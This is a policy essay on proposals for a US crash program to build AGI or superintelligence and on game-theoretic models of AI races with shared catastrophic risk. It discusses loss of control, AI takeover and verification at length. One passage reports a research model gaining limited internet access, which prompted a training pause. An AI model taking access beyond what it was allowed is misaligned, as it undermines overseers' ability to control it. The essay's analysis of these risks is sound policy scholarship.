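Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not ready to compete with China in AI, and called for more research money, more trained people and a lasting lead in chips. It said little about AGI. Its concerns about control were mostly about weapons, and it recommended a public commitment that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons.

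Congress had given the commission only three years. According to AI Today (2025), its team worked so well together that it decided to continue, and Henry Kissinger suggested modeling the new effort on a Rockefeller project he had led in the 1950s. The result was the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private research organization. SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* is entirely about AGI, which the same people had barely discussed about four years earlier. It advises the president-elect on how to get AGI first, calls for "moonshot" programs modeled on efforts like the Manhattan Project, and describes the aim as American domination.

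### The recommendation of November 2024

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) made the proposal that got the most attention. Congress set it up in 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects national security. The AGI program was the first of 32 recommendations in its 2024 report, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommends that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that is "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The commission describes AGI in two ways: as systems that match or outdo people in every kind of thinking, and as systems that would beat even the most brilliant person at any task.

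A system that equaled people in every domain would meet the first definition, but one that beats the best human at every task, as the second requires, is a superintelligence or very close to one. A member of Congress could have voted for this program expecting a very good digital office worker and funded something far more capable. White House economists have since argued in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the distinction may not matter much, because a "mere" AGI that can do all human tasks at the speed of a computer is already superintelligent. If they are right, the commission was recommending a race to superintelligence under either definition.

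The commission asked Congress to do two things. The first was to give the executive branch broad authority and funding for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. This would matter to a company that has to borrow billions for a data center and wants a customer committed for longer than one budget cycle. The second was to have the secretary of defense give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the higher of two priority levels in the system the government uses to move defense orders up the queue. A supplier short of transformers or chips would have to fill DX orders before lower-rated and commercial ones.

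The recommendation includes no budget, no deadline and no test for deciding when the country has acquired AGI. It also sets no safety conditions for training or using such a system.

### The evidence behind it

The USCC chapter proposes racing China to AGI, but almost none of its extensive evidence about Chinese industrial policy concerns AGI. The chapter describes a 2017 State Council plan that aims for leadership in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030, and an "AI+" initiative to integrate digital technology with the real economy. These ambitions are serious, but they are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of a technology spreading through an economy than to a race to build a decisive weapon.

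The chapter's comparison of the two countries also suggests that the United States had time, since the commissioners judged in late 2024 that it led in most of the building blocks of AI.

| Building block | The commission's evidence in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chinese firms about five years behind in high-volume production of leading-edge logic chips |
| Chip software | Four million developers using Nvidia's software, against a claimed 1.8 million for Huawei's, with many complaints about bugs |
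| Cloud computing | Three American firms with 67 percent of the world market, three Chinese firms with about 8 percent |
| AI models | The United States in the lead, with many Chinese efforts to catch up |

They concluded that China was unlikely to catch up at scale on high-end AI chips by itself with current technology. They also cautioned that national security probably needs a fraction of the computing power that the commercial market needs, so a country losing the commercial contest could still build a dangerous military system. This caution helps their case, but it is an argument for watching China closely and would need more support before it justified a Manhattan Project.

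Although the chapter proposes an American crash program, its history of Chinese policy criticizes techno-nationalism and cites Project 596, the national program that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964, as an early case. It also quotes researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who found that most of China's state-backed investment funds fall short because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy and incompetent management. The commissioners do not explain why an American program would avoid the same problems.

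The chapter draws on a hearing held on February 1, 2024, and published as USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). The hearing's three panels covered Chinese information technology in American networks, Chinese military uses of AI and quantum technology, and commercial applications. None of the nine witnesses came from a company building frontier AI, and no panel was devoted to AGI or to whether people could control it.

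The hearing's co-chair, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, argued that second place would be unacceptable. China has four times as many people as the United States. If it reached the same productivity, it could have four times the economic output and perhaps four times the military, so in his words, "parity means the West is losing". He called AI a "factory for intelligence" that could find weaknesses in software, locate tanks in satellite images and anticipate an adversary's next move.

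This is a reasonable argument for wanting better technology than China has. It isn't an argument for AGI in particular, because the country that invents AGI may not gain the most from it economically, as Katzke and Futerman point out. It also depends on the technology doing what its owner wants. If loss of control is a real possibility, winning could be worse than parity, and Helberg does not consider this in his opening statement.

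Loss of control is missing from the recommendation, the chapter's key findings, and the chapter's comparison of chips, software, computing power and cloud services. "Control" in those passages refers to export controls or to the Communist Party's control over Chinese science. In terms of the military utility formula, the commission argued that *B*, the benefit, is very large, and treated *p*, the probability of losing control, as if it were zero. The commissioners may have thought the risk too small to mention, or may not have considered it. Neither explanation would be reassuring, since they were asking for a system better than the best humans at everything.

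### What happened to the recommendation

In February 2025 the commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, and another member, Michael Kuiken, discussed the proposal with Axios (2025). Axios reported that both parties in Washington wanted to outcompete China and that neither Congress nor the new administration intended to regulate AI much.

By November the public recommendations no longer included the AGI program. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) asks Congress for tracking technology on exported chips and for rules that would let China rent the most advanced ones through the cloud but not buy them. The new national goal it proposes is "Quantum First" by 2030, with American leadership in quantum computing for cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. Much of the reasoning resembles the case for the AGI program. The commissioners presume that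 China is racing to build a code-breaking quantum computer and probably hiding its best work, and they warn that the first to succeed could gain an irreversible advantage. The case for racing is easier to make for quantum computing than it was for AGI, because a quantum computer has no goals of its own.

Only the eighth recommendation on the 2025 list, which concerns competition with China in advanced technology, is in a classified annex. Nobody without a clearance can rule out that it still includes the AGI program.

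In March 2026 a staff paper, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), repeated the commission's 2024 definition of AGI in a list of key concepts. But the paper's main warning is that China can use open AI models throughout its factories, collect data from them and build an advantage that depends less and less on cutting-edge chips. Someone persuaded by this would worry about losing an industrial contest even if the United States reached AGI first.

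USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, has a chapter on China's efforts to control the whole chain of AI production "from Wafer to Weights". Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a summary of the report's 30 recommendations, mentions no AGI program. It reports that the commission wants independent security assessments and time-limited permits before anyone uses Chinese models whose weights are public in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. The commission also wants exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China will not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. The proposed assessments are a form of safety testing, but they apply to Chinese models and are meant to catch data and cybersecurity risks.

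The most famous official call for an AGI race lasted one year in public. The commission more likely dropped it because private companies were already trying to build AGI than because it had become more cautious. Its current chair and vice chair, Schriver and Kuiken, had defended its work to Axios. By April 2026, White House economists wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google all aimed to build AGI or superintelligence.

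### Aschenbrenner's lead

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI before publishing *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays, in June 2024. Unlike the USCC, he gives a step-by-step forecast. He extrapolates from growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms, and finds AGI plausible by 2027. Companies could then run a vast number of copies as automated AI researchers, which might make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. The superintelligence that followed would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He expects officials to take charge once they grasp this, with some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

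Aschenbrenner also takes loss of control seriously. He considers the problem of steering systems much smarter than people unsolved but solvable, and thinks it could go badly wrong during a rapid intelligence explosion. A country that is well ahead could use part of its lead to work on safety, but if it were barely ahead, any pause would hand victory to its rival. He therefore thinks the difference between a lead of a year or two and one of a month or two could be decisive for safety as well as for power. From a strong position, the United States could also offer China a share of the benefits in return for giving up the race.

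I think this is the best argument for a crash program, and it deserves to be separated from the USCC's.

Aschenbrenner accepts that the winner of a race to superintelligence could lose control of its own system, but argues for hurrying anyway because a lead would allow time for safety work. The argument fails if the lead is too short, if nobody would use it for safety, or if China can erase it by stealing the technology.

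### Gladstone's superintelligence project

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), published in April with some passages blacked out, examines what a government would have to get right if it ran such a program. It emphasizes security, with about 26 pages on topics including the physical protection of data centers, hardware supply chains, energy, personnel and signals that leak from equipment. About 12 more pages cover AI control, including the chain of command for giving the system orders.

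The brothers told TIME that month that every American AI data center was vulnerable to Chinese espionage, and that fairly cheap sabotage could disable one for months. China also makes many of the parts that a damaged site would need. Edouard Harris warned that dozens of new sites might be impossible to retrofit to the necessary standard.

If that is right, a secure project has to start with new buildings and new suppliers, which takes years. Aschenbrenner wants the government to lock down the laboratories and stay well ahead, but locking them down properly would use up part of the lead.

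The Gladstone report is right to give control its own chapter, because even a perfectly secure site would not guarantee that operators could control the system inside. The USCC's recommendation had no equivalent to this chapter.

### How large a lead would be enough

Suppose that a state would face a 30 percent chance of losing control if it built a superintelligence at once, and that each month of safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. The table uses the formula for military utility to estimate how many months of safety work the state would need before building had a positive expected value. The numbers are only illustrations, rounded to the nearest month.

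| Risk removed each month | Harm 4 times the benefit | Harm 10 times the benefit | Harm 100 times the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 2 months | 5 months | 15 months |
| 10 percent | 4 months | 11 months | 32 months |
| 5 percent | 8 months | 23 months | 67 months |

A lead of a year or two is long enough for most of the cases in the table, but two months is enough for almost none, so Aschenbrenner's distinction is sensible. However, someone who regards human extinction as a hundred times worse than defeat needs fast progress on safety even with a two-year lead. The table also assumes that safety work keeps reducing risk. If the problem needs an idea that nobody has yet, twelve more months may remove very little risk.

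Automated researchers could help, since they might do years of safety work in months, but they could also do years of capability work. The state would also be relying on AI it did not yet fully trust when assessing whether the next AI was safe.

The size of the American lead depends on what one measures. Kyle Chan told the House select committee on China in April 2026 that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and the race to AGI, but his point was that other factors matter too. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers competing in other ways, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because Beijing has different priorities. Both accounts weaken the case for panic and suggest that the United States may already have some time to spare.

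### Whether the leader would spend it

A country has to know it is ahead before it can safely slow down, and a competent rival would hide its best work. Officials tend to assume that the rival is racing and concealing it, as the USCC's presumption about Chinese quantum research shows, and under that assumption no lead ever looks large enough to let them slow down.

The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Its scientists had feared a German bomb. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was not close to building one, but work at Los Alamos continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, and hardly anyone followed. By then the project had other purposes, including defeating Japan and gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union.

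The behavior of AI companies in 2026 is more encouraging. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and that OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so and paused training of its most capable models. Leading developers can evidently stop, at least briefly. OpenAI says it paused from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Aschenbrenner's plan could require a pause of many months rather than eleven days, possibly without any incident to point to, while intelligence officers brief the president on Chinese progress.

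A government project might be better than a company at using a lead for safety, because it has no investors to satisfy and could coordinate a halt across every laboratory. But it would answer to people who funded it in order to win. If politicians want it to do so, they would be wise to write the conditions for stopping into the program before it starts, which the USCC's proposal did not do.

### How copying shortens a lead

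A lead in AI is unusually easy to steal, since the weights of a finished model are a file. If a rival had a 5 percent chance each month of getting that file, the chance of keeping it safe for a year would be only about 54 percent. Pausing is most dangerous when a powerful system exists and its makers are studying whether they can control it. The system is most worth stealing then, and a thief would get the capability but not necessarily the safety work.

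A rival can also reproduce many of a model's abilities without breaking in, by asking it a very large number of questions and training on the answers, a method called distillation. In a joint November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data. Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reports that witnesses at a June House hearing on espionage said decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others cautioned against broad anti-China measures.

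Such findings are a doubtful reason to hurry, though hawks usually treat them as one. If Chinese developers depend on copying, a faster American program gives them better models to copy, and the gap may hardly grow. A pause might also shrink the American lead less than expected, because a follower who learns from the leader's new models has less to learn when the leader stops releasing them. This would not hold if Chinese laboratories could keep advancing on their own, and the House committee's phrase "much of" does not rule that out.

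Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, treats AI that improves AI as central to the debate over American technology controls. If progress compounds, a small head start could become a large capability gap within months. The leader could then feel safer pausing, but a single theft at the wrong time would let the rival build on the same progress.

### The Genesis Mission and the Manhattan comparison

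The closest thing to an official AI Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but it creates a scientific program at the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories descend from the wartime project. The department is to combine its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and automated laboratories into one platform. It will use the platform to train scientific models and AI agents that can test hypotheses and run parts of experiments. The priority fields include biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors.

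The order does not mention racing to AGI. Its safeguards cover cybersecurity, user vetting, and ownership of data and discoveries. It appropriated no money, but in December 2025 the department announced just over $320 million in initial investments. Chan's testimony cites an estimate from the investment firm Bridgewater that big technology companies would invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026, roughly two thousand times as much. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or some $30 billion in today's money.

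Genesis has neither the size nor the objective of a crash program for superintelligence. It resembles the Manhattan Project in bringing national laboratories, universities and companies together around a federal goal, and it could also speed up AI indirectly through better chips and cheaper energy.

The Manhattan Project comparison has been popular for reasons that have little to do with program design. In a letter reprinted in the White House's *A New Golden Age* (2026), Trump credits the project with fueling the atomic era, then moves directly to Apollo. Used this way, the project stands for national greatness. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 declared that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found progress on most of its 103 recommendations. That progress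 did not require a secret laboratory. According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), even the "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October 2026 began as a task force under the director of national intelligence, with 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities.

An AGI crash program would differ from the Manhattan Project in ways that affect both speed and safety. In 1942 the government was the only plausible builder of a bomb and could keep the work secret for years. Today companies own the models, employ the researchers and publish their ambitions, so the government would have to buy, direct or take over an industry in full view of China. The wartime scientists also knew what they were trying to make. People working on AGI under the USCC's definition could argue for years about whether they had finished, and the system could become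 dangerous before they agreed.

The Manhattan Project faced one risk of a catastrophe that could have killed its own makers, which was that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists had equations for the relevant reactions and could calculate the risk before the test. Nobody has similar equations to predict whether a superintelligence will obey, so a president who ordered a crash program would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. The USCC never asked Congress to consider that decision.

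## Formal models of a race with a shared catastrophe

A president deciding whether to start a crash program has to guess what a rival will do, and the rival has to do the same. Game theory is the mathematical study of such decisions, and since 2013 several groups have applied it to races in which one competitor's mistake could ruin everyone. A government that believes a given estimate of its chance of losing control of a superintelligence can use these models to work out what it should do and what else it needs to know, but it can't get the estimate from them.

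### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random skill level between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's own safety level.

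A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest version, no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Winning matters more when enmity is high. With *n* teams, these effects balance at *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster therefore rises with enmity and the number of teams, and falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more relative to recklessness.

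The researchers also solve the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when μ is 1.5.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
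| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Halving enmity helps in every case, and extra teams make things worse. (There is an exception when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. Only unskilled teams take big risks then, and an unskilled team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.)

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams do not know where they stand, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would win it. When everyone's skill is public, the leading team sets its safety at its lead over the next team divided by *e*, so a leader with a narrow lead takes few precautions. This partly supports Aschenbrenner's case for a long lead, since a leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful without losing the race. But the model assumes that no team can stay out of the race and that somebody always builds the AI, so it cannot show whether a state would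 do better to leave it unbuilt.

### What rivals know about each other

In the original model the team with the highest score always wins, although chance still decides whether its AI works or causes a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. The paper calls a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely, and measures this with a number *m*. A state's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)). A state with a lead of 0.1 has a 62 percent chance of winning when *m* is 5 and an 88 percent chance when *m* is 20.

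States generally take more risks in decisive races, because cutting corners is more likely to change the result. Decisiveness also affects whether openness is dangerous. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that find they are nearly level become reckless, while those that find they are far apart compete less. In one example with high enmity, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness, *m*, is above about 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as the research matures and states can see what it will take to finish. Publishing capabilities could therefore be good policy early in a race but bad near the end.

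They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed him. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The episode is good evidence that false beliefs can speed up an arms race, but weaker evidence about safety, because it concerns how many missiles the United States built rather than how carefully it built them.

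Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the eventual loser tests dangerous systems of its own. Each state then has less influence over the total risk, and less reason to take precautions. Such a race seems closer to AI development than one in which only the winner can cause a disaster.

### Whether to race at all

A small game between two states can show when a government should enter a race. Each state either races or holds back. Winning with the AI under control is worth 10, and losing to a rival who controls its AI costs 10. Loss of control costs both states 90. Its probability is *p* if one state races and *q* if both do. If both hold back, each gets 0, and if both race, each is equally likely to win. The payoffs are:

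- racing alone: (1 − *p*) × 10 − *p* × 90
- holding back while the rival races: −(1 − *p*) × 10 − *p* × 90
- both racing: −*q* × 90, because the chances of winning and losing cancel out

Racing alone beats mutual restraint only if *p* is below 10 / (10 + 90), or 10 percent. The formula for military utility gives this threshold when the harm is nine times the benefit. The table shows three cases.

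| *p* | *q* | Racing alone | Holding back while the rival races | Both racing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5 | −14 | −9 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 20% | 25% | −10 | −26 | −22.5 | Do what the rival does |
| 20% | 30% | −10 | −26 | −27 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

At 5 and 10 percent, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, but when both race, each gets −9 instead of the 0 it would get if neither raced. At 20 and 25 percent they are in a trust dilemma, and at 20 and 30 percent a state that races makes itself worse off.

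The trust dilemma and the case where a state should hold back alone differ by only five percentage points in *q*. If *p* is 20 percent, a state whose rival is already racing should stay out when entering would raise the risk of catastrophe by more than about 9 percentage points.

A fourth possibility arises at *p* = 5 percent and *q* = 20 percent, where a state should race if its rival holds back (5 against 0) and hold back if its rival races (−14 against −18). Game theorists call this Chicken. Each government gains by convincing the other that it will not stop, even though the superintelligence they are racing to build might be uncontrollable.

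Making the catastrophe larger does not always deter a state. If a second racer adds no danger, so that *q* equals *p*, the state faces the same risk of catastrophe whether it joins or not. Joining is then better however bad the catastrophe would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar problem in the race to AGI, in which the fear of coming second reduces the value of waiting and rivals deploy early as if there were no risk. In the two-state game, though, this reasoning holds only if the rival will race anyway. Both states would still rather hold back together, and if *p* is above 10 percent, neither would want to break such an arrangement.

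### The premises behind a race

Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs that motivate a race to superintelligence also imply that the race is a trust dilemma. They adopt two of their opponents' premises without defending them: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally, putting their own survival first. They argue that an adviser who accepts both premises should be afraid to race, and an adviser who rejects either one has little reason to race anyway.

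War is the earliest danger. If an American superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China and Russia would have reason to stop the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited conventional strike. The MAIM proposal turns this threat of sabotage into a policy. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Better security does not remove the danger, because a rival that can no longer keep up by stealing the research may attack instead.

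Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid an attack by China. China might not realize what is at stake, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide the project, but it would be hard to conceal the data centers, their power use and the disappearance of the researchers who join it. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, but that would require a very close race, in which the leader has no time to spare for safety.

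If the project survives, its builders could lose control of the system, and a fast enough jump in capability would make that loss more likely and more severe. Even if they keep control, an American victory could destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect, because the few people in command of a system that could defeat any foreign army could also overpower their own country's institutions. A fast and secret project would give Congress, the courts and the public little chance to set limits beforehand.

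A state has to get past all three dangers to win. If each independently had a 10 percent chance of ruining the project, the chance of at least one doing so would be 27 percent, well above the threshold in the two-state game.

However, some of these dangers support a trust dilemma better than others. War and loss of control would hurt both states, but the danger to democracy falls mainly on the winner's own citizens. The Chinese Communist Party has no liberal democracy to lose, and an American leader who expected to be one of the few people in command might not see the loss of democracy as a harm. The danger to democracy is therefore a stronger reason for American voters to worry than for either government to hold back.

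Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and say that their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. A mild preference is enough to make the game a trust dilemma, but a state may still need to be very confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. At *p* = 20 percent and *q* = 25 percent, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 26 percent likely to do the same. At 11 and 16 percent, it would need to be about 81 percent sure. Their claim that verification could be "far from perfect" is therefore true only if the dangers are well above the threshold.

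Verification is also difficult, because monitors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying without learning its military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman expect the problem to be manageable for superintelligence, because a project to build it would need enormous data centers and would be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learn to spread training over many sites or come to need much less computing power. A more immediate problem is that the leading commercial AI companies are also trying to build superintelligence and can use the same data centers for both.

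### Changing the payoffs one at a time

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a different method to derive a trust dilemma. They start with payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept, then change one number at a time. Only the order of the payoffs is meant to matter, not their size.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
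|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Count the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubt that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Add the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

These models assign a lower value to a mutual race because it could lead to catastrophe in at least five ways: takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what they are told. Even a complete technical solution to the alignment problem would remove only the risk of takeover. Reducing the other four risks also requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time and are hard to build in secret.

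A race would also weaken the safety research that supporters of racing rely on. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before a more capable one replaces it. Many safety methods only detect danger, and they are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a test finds it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether winning the race would bring dominance. AI might give a state dominance over a rival fifteen steps behind but not over one that is a single step behind, and rivals can use theft and sabotage to stay close. An intelligence explosion could produce a bigger lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case the leader would not gain dominance either.

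The table has two problems. It counts the dangers of a race only where both states race, although a lone racer can also lose control of its system. Correcting this would help the paper's case. The more serious problem is that racing alone is at least as good as mutual restraint until the last step, when the game becomes a trust dilemma. That step makes mutual restraint more valuable by adding the benefits of successful cooperation, and many supporters of racing doubt that cooperation would succeed.

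In every row, a state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a government should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that holding back makes a rival less likely to start. In July 2025 they saw no AGI race under way, and feared that a country could cause one by acting as if it had already begun.

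This reply is better than the table, and it can work even in a prisoner's dilemma. Take *p* = 5 percent and *q* = 10 percent, and suppose that an American program would certainly bring China into the race. The United States would get −9 by racing, −14 if it held back and China raced anyway, and 0 if neither raced. It should therefore hold back if the probability that China would then race is below about 64 percent. The usual argument that each side should race whatever the other does assumes that neither side's decision affects the other's, which is a strange assumption to make about two governments that watch each other closely.

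### States that see the danger differently

So far both states have had the same estimates. Suppose instead that American officials put *p* and *q* at 20 and 25 percent, while Chinese officials put them at 5 and 10. China should race whatever the United States does. American officials who know this should race too, because −22.5 is better than −26, even though they would much prefer that both countries held back. The same thing happens if Chinese officials are just as worried as the Americans but the Americans don't know it.

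A trust dilemma therefore requires each government to believe that the other is afraid. This is a good reason to share frightening evidence about how AI systems behave, even with an adversary. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work, but they point to a 2026 RAND model by Lisa Abraham and others that accounts for states' beliefs about costs and timelines.

A leader may also accept the same odds of disaster but care less about it. If a leader counts loss of control as a loss of 30 instead of 90, the threshold rises from 10 to 25 percent, and the trust dilemma at 20 and 25 percent turns into a prisoner's dilemma. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect autocracies to give disasters less weight than democracies do, partly because democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy facing such a rival also takes fewer precautions than it would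 against another democracy. Their inference from battlefield casualties to AI seems shaky, because an autocrat who can tolerate heavy losses among soldiers may be much less willing to tolerate losing control of an AI system.

Suppose instead that a state fears its rival so much that it counts defeat as a loss of 90, the same as the catastrophe. Racing alone is no more attractive than before. But at *p* = 20 percent and *q* = 30 percent, holding back is no longer the best reply to a racing rival, and the state would need to be about 78 percent sure of its rival's restraint before holding back. Advisers who describe defeat as the end of the nation therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even if they also accept that the technology could kill everyone.

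### Safer technology can encourage racing

Safety research that lowers *p* and *q* can make catastrophe more likely. If it lowers *p* from 20 to 5 percent and *q* from 25 to 10 percent, it turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Two states that had trusted each other enough to hold back, and so faced no risk, would now race and face a 10 percent chance of catastrophe.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds this effect in a more detailed model and calls it risk compensation. Two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent per attempt. Above that level the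 weaker state may wait, and above about 20 percent both states may become more cautious. A small improvement in safety can therefore increase the total risk, while a large enough improvement reduces it.

Safety research still helps states that would have raced anyway, since lowering *q* from 25 to 10 percent raises their payoff from −22.5 to −9. Stafford and colleagues likewise find that safety improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter rivals are already willing to deploy the most dangerous version. Safety research does the most harm when it lowers the risk just enough that states that would otherwise have waited decide to race.

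*Safety Not Guaranteed* also differs from the model by Armstrong and his coauthors on whether close races are more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind and only moderately hostile waits until it catches up. A capable laggard facing a bitter enemy gambles on a version of the technology it does not fully understand, because it expects to lose otherwise. If that laggard catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, and the total risk falls. Armstrong and his coauthors found that a leader that can see its rivals' skills is most reckless when a rival is close behind. The long American lead that Aschenbrenner wants might therefore make the United States more careful and China more desperate, and the models do not show which effect would be larger.

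### Holding back out of self-interest

Most supporters of a moratorium on superintelligence accept that it needs an agreement. Roussel and colleagues look for conditions under which a state would pause without one. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a state that pauses and still wins has none. They measure the harm from the catastrophe, *C*, in multiples of the value of a safe victory.

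With two evenly matched states, a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give two thresholds. Both states race if *C* is below about 1.6, are in a trust dilemma if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and should pause whatever the other does if it is above 8.9. More uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence lowers the thresholds, to about 0.8 and 2.2 in another example. If one state is far ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard races. With a leader that would win 88 percent of the time on equal terms, this happens when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

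The result for a state acting alone is weaker than it looks because it depends on how the model treats a pause. Pausing only slows a state down, so the state still has some chance of building a superintelligence first, with complete safety. Against an equal that races, it would win about 18 percent of the time in the low-uncertainty example, and each win would prevent a possible catastrophe. If a pausing state had no chance of winning, as under a real ban, the rival's project would carry the same 15 percent risk whether or not the state raced, so racing would be the better reply at any value of *C*.

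A more realistic model could restore the case for stopping alone. Roussel and colleagues note that their race ends when one state succeeds, whereas in reality the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence and lose control of it too. Two projects would then be more dangerous than one, and if the difference were large enough, a state would have reason to stay out of the race.

### Stopping a race that has already begun

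At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a trust dilemma between companies. An interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

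In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that are already racing, and they note that the model may also apply to states such as the United States and China. Each firm improves its technology until it decides to stop, and it can't start again. The danger comes from pushing the frontier forward, so once both firms stop, they can keep earning money from what they have built.

Each firm weighs how fast its profits would grow if it continued against the risk of disaster. If another month of development would raise its future profits by 3 percent, it should continue when the risk for that month is 2 percent. If the risk is 4 percent, it should stop, provided that its rival stops too. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race always ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue.

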